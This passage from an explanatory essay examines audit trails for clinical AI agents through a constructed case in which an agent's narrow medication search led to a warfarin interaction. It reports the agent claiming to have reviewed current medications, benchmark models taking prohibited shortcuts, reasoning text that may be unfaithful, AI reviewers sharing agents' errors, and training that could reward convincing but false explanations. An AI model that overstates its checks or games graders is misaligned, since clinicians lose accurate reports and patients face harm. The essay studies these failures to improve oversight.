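If the third premise holds, the benefit is large. Suppose again that an agent makes 20 serious errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer that flags 95% of errors and 5% of sound cases would flag 19 errors and 499 sound cases. Clinicians could check all 518 in about ten hours. A random sample of that size would include only about one error on average. But these rates are hypothetical, and no study described here has measured them for a reviewer of clinical agents' trails.

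### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch one error as another. If it was trained on similar material, it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Let s be the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer shares and m the share of the others that it misses:

share of errors missed = s + (1 − s) × m

If the reviewer misses 5% of the errors it does not share (m = 5%), it will miss on average 1 of the 20 errors when it shares none of them, and between 10 and 11 when it shares half.

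One CliniCARE-Bench case shows how widely AI systems can share an error. A patient with cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver, had become confused and had fluid in the abdomen. An infection of that fluid can cause such confusion, but nobody had taken a sample, so an infection could not be ruled out from the record. The correct verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the sixteen systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence from 78% to 100%. Seven of them (one Claude system, all three Gemini systems and three open-weight models) claimed that there was no infection.

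Asking the same reviewer again would not help much. When Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 cases, each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases. More computation didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 either, which scored between 71.6% and 72.3% at three levels of reasoning effort.

Supporters of AI review reply that hospitals can use a reviewer built on a different model. ARPA-H requires the supervisor's developers to train it independently of the heart agent, partly to keep it from simply agreeing with that agent. There is some evidence that disagreement between models can indicate which cases need a person. CliniCARE-Bench's reference verdicts came from a vote among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which had the full criteria for every answer. Clinicians who checked a sample of these verdicts agreed with all 46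 unanimous ones, but with only 18 of the 24 decided two to one.

The clinicians accepted all 46 unanimous verdicts in the sample, but this is less reassuring than it seems. A sample of that size is compatible with a rejection rate of about 6%. More importantly, the clinicians judged the evidence that the models had found and did not search the records themselves. If all three models had missed the same document, the clinicians would probably have missed it too.

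Using a different model for review also doesn't help if both systems rely on the same incomplete data. ARPA-H asks the heart agent's developers to connect it to national networks for exchanging health records, which might reveal prescriptions written elsewhere. ARPA-H's list of required functions for the supervisor does not include such a connection.

### What the reviewer reads

A reviewer that reads only the agent's reasoning text cannot independently tell whether the text is faithful. It may also rate a well-written justification above a clumsy but faithful one. The obvious remedy is to give it the execution log as well. In CliniCARE-Bench, the AI judge accepted a system's claim about its method only if the logged tool calls supported it, and otherwise graded what the system had actually done.

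Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as accurate as the leading systems, but about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. A reviewer that looked only at the verdicts would have missed these shortcuts. But the agent's log doesn't contain evidence the agent never requested, so the reviewer also needs either access to the patient's records or a rubric for identifying what the agent failed to search.

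The rubric has to be specific. Both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a definite answer in the cirrhosis case when they had only the audit question. In the vote on the reference verdict, at least one of them must have answered "lack of data", unless this was among the 11 cases that clinicians decided. The full criteria may explain the different answers, although a single case can't rule out chance.

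### Who checks the reviewer

An AI reviewer can be wrong, so its work also needs review. If another AI system does that review, that system needs checking too. To avoid an endless chain of reviewers, supporters propose testing the AI reviewer on cases that people have already labeled, then continuing to check a sample of its decisions.

CliniCARE-Bench shows how difficult it is to keep AI judges separate from the systems they judge. GPT-5.5 voted on the reference verdicts, competed in the benchmark and served as the main judge. It also had the highest accuracy, though it led Claude Opus 5 by only about four cases. Its vote made no difference to the 556 verdicts on which all three voting models agreed, but it could have decided some of the 183 on which they split two to one. Chatrath and colleagues had five AI judges regrade the process scores and found no sign that judges favored their own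 model family when grading citations of guidelines. They acknowledge that two other measures still depend on GPT-5.5 alone and that an independent judge should repeat the test.

The panel disagreed on 16% of the rubric's criteria. The most disputed criteria were the ones experts had independently identified as unclear, so disagreement between judges can help a hospital improve its rubric.

Human labels also have limits. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 CliniCARE-Bench cases agreed on 80% of the verdicts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats some faulty steps as dependent on the annotator's perspective and scores reviewers on a ranked list rather than a single answer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that labeling is also expensive because finding the decisive step can require considerable expertise.

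The labeled cases a hospital uses must include errors of omission. The hospital could take past cases in which pharmacists found a missing medicine, restore the incomplete list the agent would have seen, and count how often the reviewer detected the omission. If all the test cases contained errors visible in the trail, a reviewer could pass the test and still approve every order like the one in the warfarin case.

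### An AI reviewer in the warfarin case

The table shows how an AI reviewer would probably respond to the sample trail, depending on what it can read. These outcomes are hypothetical.

| What the reviewer has | What it finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | "No interacting medicines" | Passes the order |
| Reasoning text and execution log | Two medicines, neither of which rules out the antibiotic | Passes the order |
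| The same, with a rubric that asks which sources the search covered | The search excluded outside prescriptions | Sends the case to the physician with a question |
| The same, with access to pharmacy records | A recent supply of warfarin | Stops the order |

The agent drafted the order at 10:42:04, and the physician opened it more than five minutes later. Even a reviewer far slower than ARPA-H's one-second target would have had time to put a warning on the screen.

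Pharmacy records can also list drugs that the patient no longer takes, and they can be incomplete, so a search that finds no warfarin would not prove that the order was safe. Access to these records matters more here than the second model. If the agent had searched them itself, it might never have proposed the antibiotic. Once both drugs were on one list, an ordinary interaction alert could have stopped the order without an AI reviewer. A second model would be more useful if the only clue were in free text, such as a nurse's note that the woman goes to a clinic every few weeks to have her clotting checked.

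## What a trail can establish about accountability

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organization has to explain a decision and bear its consequences. If the family of the woman who bled asked the hospital who was accountable, they might want to know what happened, who owes them an explanation, who will pay for her care, or whether somebody behaved badly. An audit trail can answer much of the first question but helps much less with the others.

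### Four meanings of accountability

| Notion | Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | What happened, and in what order? | Complete records and interviews |
| Answerability | Who must explain it, and to whom? | A law, contract or professional rule that names someone |
| Liability | Who must pay for the harm? | The law on negligence and defective products |
| Blame | Does anyone deserve censure? | A judgment about what a person knew and could reasonably have done |

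These questions often have different answers. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's mistake even if no manager did anything wrong. A supplier can explain in detail how its agent failed yet owe nothing if the hospital accepted that risk in the contract. A physician may have to explain a decision to a licensing board even if the board then finds no fault with the decision.

Patients and clinicians seem to draw some of these distinctions too. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) surveyed 42 people, including 19 patients and 13 health professionals. Of these, 37 rated accountability, defined as a professional being able to fully justify a decision to use AI, as essential or important. Only 28 gave those ratings to responsibility, defined as being open to praise or blame for the outcome. The survey was a small pilot, and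 the researchers recruited respondents through social media and existing networks, so the figures may not reflect wider opinion.

### The case for trails

Supporters of audit trails usually begin with traceability and end with responsibility:

1. The trail shows what happened.
2. It shows why.
3. It shows who could have known about the danger and prevented the harm.
4. Responsibility can therefore be assigned.

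The argument is most persuasive from the patient's side. One respondent to the PEG-AI survey, who has a chronic illness, wanted "a paper trail documenting the reasoning behind each decision" if treatment went wrong, and the same transparency if AI had been involved. This was one person's comment, but 34 of the 42 respondents rated adequate records of AI use essential or important, and some cited future litigation as a reason.

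Besides a trail, the respondent wanted every professional involved to be able to answer questions in depth. Elsewhere in the survey, they wrote that insight, change and compensation mattered more than blame. A hospital that provided only a perfect log would not have met these other wishes.

Still, the other wishes are hard to meet without a log. An injured patient starts with almost no information about what the software did. Without a trail, she depends on the memories of people she may sue and on a company's account of its own product. The trail is a record made before anyone knows there will be a dispute. It can also protect clinicians. If the agent's output stated that it had reviewed the woman's current medications when it had not, the log is the physician's best evidence of having been misinformed.

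In the warfarin case, a pharmacist could establish from the two prescriptions and the blood tests that the antibiotic probably caused the bleed, without knowing anything about the model. The model's version and output matter for the narrower question of how the antibiotic came to be ordered. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, therefore goes too far for this case when it argues that neither an internal review nor a court can determine causality unless someone can reconstruct which model version ran, what it produced and how uncertain it was.

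### Testing the argument on the warfarin case

A trail supports the first step best. The sample trail shows a search limited to the hospital's own orders, a list of two medicines, a draft order and an acceptance 22 seconds after the physician opened the proposal. But the trail covers the four main parties unevenly. The physician appears by name, with times to the second, while the hospital appears as the source of a list, and the supplier and the model developer appear at most as version numbers.

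Those three had made their decisions months earlier. Somebody at the hospital or the supplier had connected the agent to an incomplete list, somebody had written its instructions, and the developer had trained a model that would describe two entries from one hospital as "current medications". The woman's trail records none of these decisions, and it is most detailed about the person who had control for the last few seconds.

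The second step is weaker because the agent's stated reason may not be what produced the order. Al-Horani and Tadesse ask whether an auditor should be satisfied that an explanation exists, or whether someone must first check that it is accurate. A plausible but false explanation can lead people to blame the wrong party. If the agent proposes this antibiotic for every urinary infection, its sentence about the medication list directs attention to the hospital that kept the list, although the agent is at fault.

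The trail also leaves out the reasons for the human decisions. The hospital may have excluded outside prescriptions because of cost, privacy or a technical obstacle, or because nobody thought of them. A judge or a family would probably find some of these reasons much more acceptable than others.

A framework from the American Medical Association (AMA) offers a useful test for the third step. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, providers who follow the October 2026 framework for clinical agents should decide how accountable each party is by asking what authority and control it had, what it knew about the risks, and whether it could have prevented or limited the harm. The table applies the last two criteria to the constructed case.

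| Party | What it might have done | What the trail shows | Where to look for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Asked the woman about other medicines | Acceptance after 22 seconds | Interviews, the screen as displayed, the morning's workload |
| Hospital | Added pharmacy records or a warning about the gap | The list excluded outside prescriptions | Configuration records, hazard log, earlier incidents |
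| Supplier | Had the agent search more widely or state the limit | The narrow search | The agent's instructions, test results, complaints from other hospitals |
| Model developer | Trained the model not to overstate what it had checked | The overstated sentence | Training and test records, the hidden reasoning |

Most of the evidence about what each party knew is in the last column, because that knowledge depends on the party's history and a trail covers only one case. If three other hospitals had already told the supplier that its agent missed outside prescriptions, the supplier would be in a much worse position, but every entry in the woman's trail would be the same.

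The fourth step, assigning responsibility, doesn't follow from the other three, because it depends on what each party was supposed to do, and a record of events can't establish that. In a negligence claim, an injured patient generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and caused her harm. A trail can provide evidence of the failure and of what caused the harm, but the duty comes from law, contracts and professional rules. Identical trails at two hospitals could lead to different findings of responsibility if one hospital had hired the supplier to compare each patient's medicines with pharmacy records and the other had kept that job for its own staff.

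### When several agents share the work

The constructed case has one agent. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles about systems in which several agents divide a task. It describes how an early mistake can grow when later agents treat it as fact. Because no single agent controls the final result, investigators may struggle to say which one failed, or whether to hold the developer, the hospital or the clinician responsible. The review gathers arguments and scattered studies, and does not measure how often this happens to patients.

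Suppose the hospital used three agents. The first retrieves the woman's medication list and notes that it excludes outside prescriptions. The second checks the list for interactions, finds none, and passes on its result without the note. The third treats the result as complete and drafts the order.

If the audit trail included every message between the agents, an investigator could find the handover at which the note disappeared. Xie and colleagues report proposals to have agents communicate in ordinary language so that people can read these messages. They also discuss cryptographically secured logs, whose value depends on how detailed they are and whether designers can describe the agents' interactions precisely enough to record them.

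Divided control among organizations is harder to fix with better logging. The hospital might have bought the three agents from three suppliers, each of which had tested its own product. The log would show where the note was lost, but if nobody had agreed to test the agents together, it could not show who should have done so.

### A complete log and nobody who must answer

In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), the lawyer James Hennessy asks who should get the ticket if a police officer sees a driverless taxi speeding. The officer could cite the vehicle, its software developer or the passenger. A speed camera would not help, because nobody disputes how fast the taxi was going and the officer still lacks a rule for deciding whom to cite.

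Medicine has few such rules for AI. A survey by the World Health Organization's European office, published in November 2025 and cited by Becker's Hospital Review, found that fewer than one in ten countries had liability standards for errors by AI systems. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the health-law scholar I. Glenn Cohen says that no federal regulator, and probably no state regulator, ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI. Hospitals mostly do their own checking, and some cannot afford it. Such a hospital could store every log its supplier offers without anyone reading them.

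Contracts can also make one party pay for harm that another caused. Under an indemnification clause, one party agrees to cover another's legal costs and damages. If the hospital had signed such a clause in the supplier's favor, it might have to pay damages for the bleed even if the trail showed that the supplier's settings caused it.

Scattered logs make it even harder to find someone who can answer. Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, describes hospitals where several AI tools read records through one shared account, so nobody has a single record of which person or agent read which chart. In a survey by his data-security company, Kiteworks, 50% of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals said they could not produce a complete record of AI access to data within one business day. Kiteworks has an interest in the problem, and the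 respondents appear to come from many industries, so the figure is only a rough guide to hospitals.

Hennessy points out that physicians remain accountable to state licensing boards whatever AI they use. A board can question the physician who signed the order, but model developers hold no license that it could revoke.

### The clinician who signed

The most serious objection to audit trails is that they may mainly document the conduct of the clinician, who had little time and little say in how the system worked. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Xie and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may accept this role. Users who worked with confident AI agents credited the system with successes but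 blamed themselves for failures.

One patient's trail does not show the physician's workload, which could make the 22 seconds in the warfarin case less damning. If the physician had 60 proposals to approve that day and needed five minutes to check each patient's outside prescriptions, those checks alone would have taken five hours. A fair review would also need the trails for the other 59 proposals and records of the staffing decisions that gave one physician so many.

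Several respondents to the PEG-AI survey questioned whether clinicians should be held responsible for the AI they use. One wrote that clinicians can be responsible for using AI only if they have a viable option not to use it, and complained that people who have never seen a patient introduce these systems and then hold staff responsible. Another placed responsibility on the hospital, which chooses what to buy. A third thought it unfair to praise or blame a clinician for the results of an AI system that acts completely independently.

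This defense has a limit, though. Asking patients what else they take is an ordinary part of prescribing, and one question to the woman might have been enough. Approval would also be pointless if it carried no responsibility. In the survey, 36 of the 42 respondents thought it essential or important for professionals to know that they are responsible for their use of AI. Basile Njei of the Yale School of Medicine, quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive, wants clinicians to treat an agent as a member of their team, understand its work, and then take responsibility for the decision. That is reasonable for a physician with one agent and ten patients, but much less so for one with 60 proposals waiting for approval.

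How fair the trail is to the physician therefore depends on what else the hospital stores with it. The screen as the physician saw it, the number of proposals waiting and any hospital policy on how thoroughly to check them would all help a reviewer judge whether the physician had real control.

### Proposals to share responsibility

The AMA sought to limit physicians' liability for using AI in principles it approved in November 2023. Its framework for clinical agents, released on 13 October 2026, starts from the idea that an AI system should earn its clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Under the framework, providers should specify what the agent does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable for its risks and outcomes.

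A second framework followed on 29 October and dealt with liability directly. Balonis reports that it holds healthcare organizations accountable for how they select, implement, govern and monitor AI systems, and physicians accountable for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. Under the framework, physician oversight can't substitute for adequate evidence and system design. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets indemnification clauses in suppliers' contracts.

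On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, went further. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will campaign for legislation to protect doctors from lawsuits over rejecting an AI tool's advice or not using the tool. When a defective AI product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable rather than the physician.

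The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals predictably move liability toward hospitals and companies. But the "meaningfully exercise" test would not always favor physicians. If the screen had shown that the medication list excluded outside prescriptions, the physician would have had a real chance to judge whether that mattered. If it showed only "Reviewed current medications", whoever decided what the agent would search and report had already made most of the judgment.

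The wording on the screen would thus affect both the woman's safety and the division of liability. This could give suppliers an incentive to put "this list may be incomplete" on every proposal, whether or not anything was missing, and later argue that the physician had been warned. Physicians would soon stop noticing the warning. Reviewers should therefore check whether a warning was specific to the patient and how often the same physician had seen it that week.

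The Pillay Framework, proposed in Becker's Hospital Review, divides the duties in more detail. Developers would answer for design choices, training data, performance claims, known limitations and disclosure of updates. Health systems would answer for purchasing, local testing, security, training and how the tool fits into clinical work. Clinicians would answer for using the tool appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and documenting when they relied on it or overrode it. A clinician would also remain the final decision-maker for every diagnosis and treatment. This gives the patient a person to question, but it also means the log would always list a clinician as having made the final decision.

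These proposals sort the parties into developers, health systems and clinicians. The warfarin case, however, has two developers, the supplier that built the agent and the company that trained the model inside it. If the model overstated what it had checked, the supplier might say it bought the model in good faith, and the model developer might say the supplier should have tested it for medical use. Liability between them would probably depend on a contract that neither the hospital nor the patient has seen.

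For now, these are recommendations. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that the AMA's framework for agents sets no requirements for physicians or developers. The Federation of State Medical Boards began work in October on recommendations for boards that oversee the use of clinical AI. California law goes further and requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgment when they use such tools. That duty falls on the facility, so a log of 22-second approvals could be evidence about how the hospital organized the work as well as about the physician.

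European law gives manufacturers a stronger reason to keep good logs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. A missing log could then count against the manufacturer instead of the patient. The directive does not cover negligence claims against the hospital or physician, which remain under national law.

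### Health-record logs in malpractice cases

Courts already have experience with a simpler kind of trail, the audit log of the electronic health record. American malpractice lawyers often request this log, which can show when a physician opened a test result, whether anyone changed a note after the patient deteriorated, and whether the doctor who signed the chart ever looked at it. It can confirm or contradict testimony given years later.

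In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to give a patient the audit trail for the period just after his surgery. The court considered the trail relevant to his care and thought it would help his lawyers find out whether the hospital's records were complete and unaltered. Some other American judges have refused such requests when the patient gave no particular reason for needing more than the ordinary chart.

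Readers can easily infer too much from these logs. An entry showing that a physician opened a page does not prove that the physician read it. A note saved at 3 p.m. may describe something that happened at noon. Each side may therefore need an expert to explain what the software does and does not record.

### What an agent's log would add

An ordinary audit log might show that the physician opened the woman's medication list that morning. An agent's trail could also record the list the agent received, the limits of its search, its proposal and which version of the agent made it. If the conditions for a fair re-run were met, an expert could test whether a complete list would have changed the proposal. The patient's lawyer could use the result to link the hospital's incomplete list to the antibiotic.

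The layers of the trail would not all carry the same weight as evidence in court. In American federal courts, the hearsay rule restricts the use of statements people made outside court. Judges have generally held that the rule does not apply to data a machine produces automatically, but whoever offers the data must still show that the system produces accurate results. This is fairly easy for an execution log because an engineer can explain how the software records each tool call.

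For reasoning text, much would depend on what the lawyer wanted to prove. The physician's lawyer might offer the sentence "Reviewed current medications" to show what the physician had read. An accurate copy would be enough for this purpose, even if the sentence was false. The supplier's lawyer might offer the same text to show that the agent relied on the hospital's list, and that the hospital was therefore at fault. That lawyer would need to show that the text faithfully describes how the model reached its proposal. The other side could answer with experiments in which models followed a wrong hint without mentioning it.

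No published court decision appears to address how much weight an AI agent's reasoning text deserves as evidence of why it acted. Trial judges settle many disputes about evidence in unpublished orders, so one may have ruled on the question without attracting notice. Liability is unsettled too. Hennessy said in September 2026 that there was not yet enough case law to determine how courts would divide it when a clinician follows an agent's advice and a patient is harmed.

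### What an acceptance or an override implies

An acceptance in the log proves that somebody using the physician's account approved the order. It doesn't prove that the physician read the explanation, agreed with it, or checked the medication list. A court would normally ask what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same situation. The 22 seconds would be evidence, but wouldn't settle the question. If hospital policy required physicians to confirm every patient's medicines before signing, the same 22 seconds would count much more heavily against the physician.

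A physician who overrides the agent takes a different risk. If the agent was right, the log shows that the physician rejected a correct warning, and the patient's lawyer can use it as evidence. A physician who expects this may accept doubtful proposals because following the agent feels safer. The AMA's November policy is aimed at this fear, but it would not protect the physician in the warfarin case, who accepted the proposal. That physician would have to rely on the AMA's other request, that companies pay for harm from defective products, and show that the agent was defective and had not just been given an incomplete list.

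The design of the record can make the imbalance worse. Becker's Hospital Review recommends that clinicians log each override with a brief reason. The reason may later protect them, but if accepting takes one click and overriding takes a typed sentence, a busy physician has another motive to accept. A hospital could reduce the difference in effort by offering a short list of common reasons, or by asking for a brief confirmation when a physician accepts a high-risk order.

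A physician's recorded reason for rejecting a recommendation can be useful for more than the physician's defense. If the physician had asked the woman about her medicines, learned that she took warfarin and rejected the antibiotic, the recorded reason, "Patient takes warfarin, prescribed elsewhere", would have been the first mention of the drug in the trail.

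## Whether trails lead to learning from errors

A physician who rejects an antibiotic because the patient takes warfarin protects that patient, but the recorded reason helps later patients only if someone reads it and changes something. To learn from an error, people have to notice it, find its cause, make a change, measure whether the change worked, and share the lesson with others who could make the same mistake.

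| Step | What a trail can contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Rejected proposals, contradictions between text and log | The patient's outcome |
| Find the cause | The search, its result, and the inputs for a re-run | The missing prescription, the workload, the reasons for human decisions |
| Change something | The point where a change might work | Money, staff time and authority |
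| Measure the effect | Counts of the same faulty search before and after | Rates of harm and a comparison group |
| Share the lesson | An example that others can examine | Permission to share it, and someone who acts on it |

The trail in the warfarin case ends at 10:47:52, when the physician accepts the order without edits. If the woman bleeds days later and goes to another hospital, her trail will look the same as that of a patient who recovered. MedLog, the logging protocol from Noori and colleagues, has a field for later outcomes, but someone has to fill it by linking the log to admissions, test results and deaths. Even then, a bleed in a 74-year-old on warfarin can have several causes, so the link would only identify a case worth investigating.

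Trails are better at preserving near misses. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, which describes a method for improving incident reports, notes that voluntary reporting assumes that many near misses with the same causes usually come before a harmful event, and that witnesses can describe conditions that people would otherwise soon forget. When a physician rejects an antibiotic because of an outside prescription, the software stores the near miss even if nobody reports it, and a quality team can count such rejections without waiting for a patient to bleed. But hospitals still need witness reports, because the log won't show that the physician was covering two wards that morning.

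### What clinicians can learn at a case conference

Investigators in a four-hospital trial plan to use case conferences to detect harm from an AI system that predicts the risk of cardiac arrest in general ward patients but does not propose treatment. According to the trial's protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, they will report on the trial at each hospital's regular mortality and cardiac arrest conferences. Anyone there who suspects that the system contributed to harm, for instance by disrupting work on the ward, can contact the local lead investigator and the chair of the trial's safety board directly. This gives clinicians a quick way to raise a concern, but a protocol can't show whether they will use it or whether patients will benefit.

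A conference could use an agent's trail to reduce the effect of hindsight. The presenter could first show only what the physician saw at 10:47, ask everyone what they would have done, and then reveal the log and the outcome. If most of them would have signed, the problem probably lies more in the list and the screen than in one physician's carelessness.

The attendees would learn that "current medications" may cover only this hospital's orders. That knowledge protects patients only while each physician remembers it, and new physicians will not have attended the conference. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) argue in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* that discovering that someone forgot something is trivial unless the hospital then changes the work to rely less on memory.

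### How many errors hospitals follow up

Federal inspectors in the United States have measured how often hospitals complete the first three steps. They checked how hospitals had responded to harm that an earlier review had found among hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals had not recorded about half of these events in any reporting or surveillance system. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and made improvements after even fewer.

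Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), by a management consultant, reports that hospitals missed 49% of the events. Among 48 recorded events with enough information, they investigated 17 and changed something after 11. At these rates, hospitals would record about 51 of every 100 harm events, investigate about 18 and make a change after about 12. The last two numbers are rough because they rest on so few cases.

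Most chances to learn are lost before anyone would open an audit trail. Of the 100 events, 49 went unrecorded and another 33 or so were recorded but not investigated, whereas about two-thirds of investigations led to some change. Better evidence about causes would therefore help with only about 18 of the 100 events, unless trails also led hospitals to investigate more often. A good log might do that by making it quicker to reconstruct events. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, found that investigations took between 3 and 90 hours in the four studies that reported the time.

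According to Lean Blog, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, and reporting was not standard practice for 16%. Bleeding is a well-known side effect of warfarin, so staff in the warfarin case might never ask whether an AI agent had contributed to the woman's bleeding.

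The capture rate seems to have improved. In 2012, HHS OIG found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of harm events. But the newer figure also includes events captured by other surveillance systems, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

Software may also help people notice harm. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes an AI tool that searches patients' records for signs of harm. It cites an estimate that more than 95% of the safety events documented in medical records never reach the official reports. Such a tool could find the woman's bleed in her chart and prompt someone to look at the agent's trail, but only if she returned to the same hospital or the tool could read the other hospital's records.

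### Weak remedies and repeated events

When hospitals do investigate, they tend to recommend changes that experts expect to be ineffective. Researchers often grade recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A strong recommendation is to change the system, for example by simplifying a process or making the wrong action impossible. A medium one, such as a checklist, depends partly on people following it. A weak one, such as training or a warning, relies on people to remember or be more careful.

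Two studies applied versions of this scale to root cause analyses across whole public health systems. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covered the Australian state of Victoria, and *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) covered Hong Kong.

| Place | Analyses | Recommendations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
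| Victoria | 227 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Hong Kong | 214 | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |

In Hong Kong, 61% of recommendations were for training, education or counseling. Most of the events (64%) were medication errors that could have led to death or permanent harm, so these results are relevant to the warfarin case. One analysis concerned a patient who had received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. The investigators blamed unclear spoken communication among a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, but did not explain how it had been unclear. They recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

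Lea and colleagues reviewed 11 studies, including the two in the table, and could categorize 4,579 recommendations from ten of them. Of the 3,262 that fit the scale, 6.8% were strong and 65% were weak. Another 656 were too vague to classify.

The same kinds of events also recur. Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 root cause analyses from one American academic hospital between 2001 and 2008. Surgeons there continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital analyzed every case. After one retained sponge, the team concluded that the policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed re-emphasizing the policy at staff meetings. In a Dutch survey cited by *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis*, most hospital executives responsible for patient safety said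 serious events had recurred at their hospitals.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The scale grades remedies by how well they are expected to work, and Lea and colleagues point out that it has little empirical support in healthcare, so a "weak" remedy may work better than its grade suggests. Repeated events also don't prove that the analyses were useless, because a hospital performing 35,000 operations a year might have left more sponges in patients without the analyses. In one of the 11 studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed, local managers rated 84% of 277 completed actions as having made things better or much better. But managers may judge such changes generously, and none of the studies reported comprehensively how often incidents recurred. Lea and colleagues found no evidence that the investigations had improved care.

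An audit trail could make some of these analyses more precise. If the three people in the gentamicin case had communicated through logged messages, the investigators could have read exactly what each one wrote. But a trail doesn't give a quality team the authority to redesign a medication system, and it may make a weak remedy more tempting. If an entry shows that a named physician accepted an order after 22 seconds, the team might respond with only a reminder to read proposals carefully.

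Hospitals could also learn more from trails by analyzing many at once. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) criticize the usual practice of examining each incident in isolation. If an investigator finds from one trail that a search excluded outside prescriptions, a quality team with 10,000 trails can count how many orders followed the same search. The team would then have a much better case for spending money on the medication list.

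### Changing the AI system

The agent itself improves only if people change something about it. They can correct its data, edit its prompt, store past errors as test cases, retrain the model, or add to its memory, which is text the software saves from earlier cases and gives to the model in later ones.

| Change | How it might help after the warfarin case | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data source | The list shows prescriptions from elsewhere | Drugs the patient has stopped taking appear as current |
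| Edit the prompt | The agent asks about outside prescriptions | It asks so often that physicians stop reading its questions |
| Store the case as a test | Developers can check each new version for the same error | They tune the agent to this case and miss similar ones |
| Retrain the model | The model treats short lists with more caution | It gets worse at something it used to do well |
| Add to the agent's memory | Later runs include a reminder about the gap | One mistaken note affects every later patient |

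Each change therefore requires new tests, including tests of tasks that seem unrelated to the error. Al-Horani and Tadesse describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier ability when developers train it on new data. In their example, a model that reads medical images forgets the patterns of rare tumors. They want hospitals to be able to return to the previous version if an update performs badly, so someone must keep that version. The agent's memory must be kept too, because an investigator re-running a decision needs the notes that the agent had on that day.

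Thongprayoon and colleagues recommend updating clinical agents in supervised cycles and evaluating each new version before it returns to use. They think an agent probably should not alter its own behavior during high-risk care without strict safeguards. Developers could learn from clinicians' overrides and from confirmed outcomes. The outcomes are essential because if training treated every accepted order as good, the warfarin order would count as a success and similar orders would become more likely.

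Passing a test once isn't enough. An agent that makes the error in one run out of ten will pass a single test 90% of the time, but will pass 20 runs in a row only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). A useful set of tests for the warfarin case would include the original inputs, variations with other drugs or other missing sources, and patients who take nothing else and should receive the antibiotic. It should also include ordinary cases that the old version of the agent handled well. The hospital should withhold some of the cases from the developers so that they can't tune the agent to all of them.

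### Why better-looking reasoning may not help

A supplier might respond to the bleed by training the model to write better explanations, rewarding it when graders score its reasoning text highly. The graders would probably like the sentence "I checked all her medicines, including those prescribed elsewhere, and found no interactions." The agent could search outside records before writing that sentence, or write it without searching. If the graders see only the text, both earn the same reward, and skipping the search takes fewer steps.

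Such training could make the text more convincing without making it more faithful, and false claims would then be harder to notice. It would be safer to reward results that the model can't produce just by describing them, such as a wider search recorded in the execution log or an order that pharmacists judge safe after seeing the complete list of medicines. This should improve what the agent does, but developers would still have to test whether its explanations had become more faithful, by changing a cause of the decision and checking whether the explanation changed too.

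### Whether reviewing trails has reduced errors

None of the studies described here tested whether reviewing the audit trails of AI agents reduced clinical errors. A study could test this by comparing wards or hospitals that review the trails with others that do not, and counting errors the same way in both.

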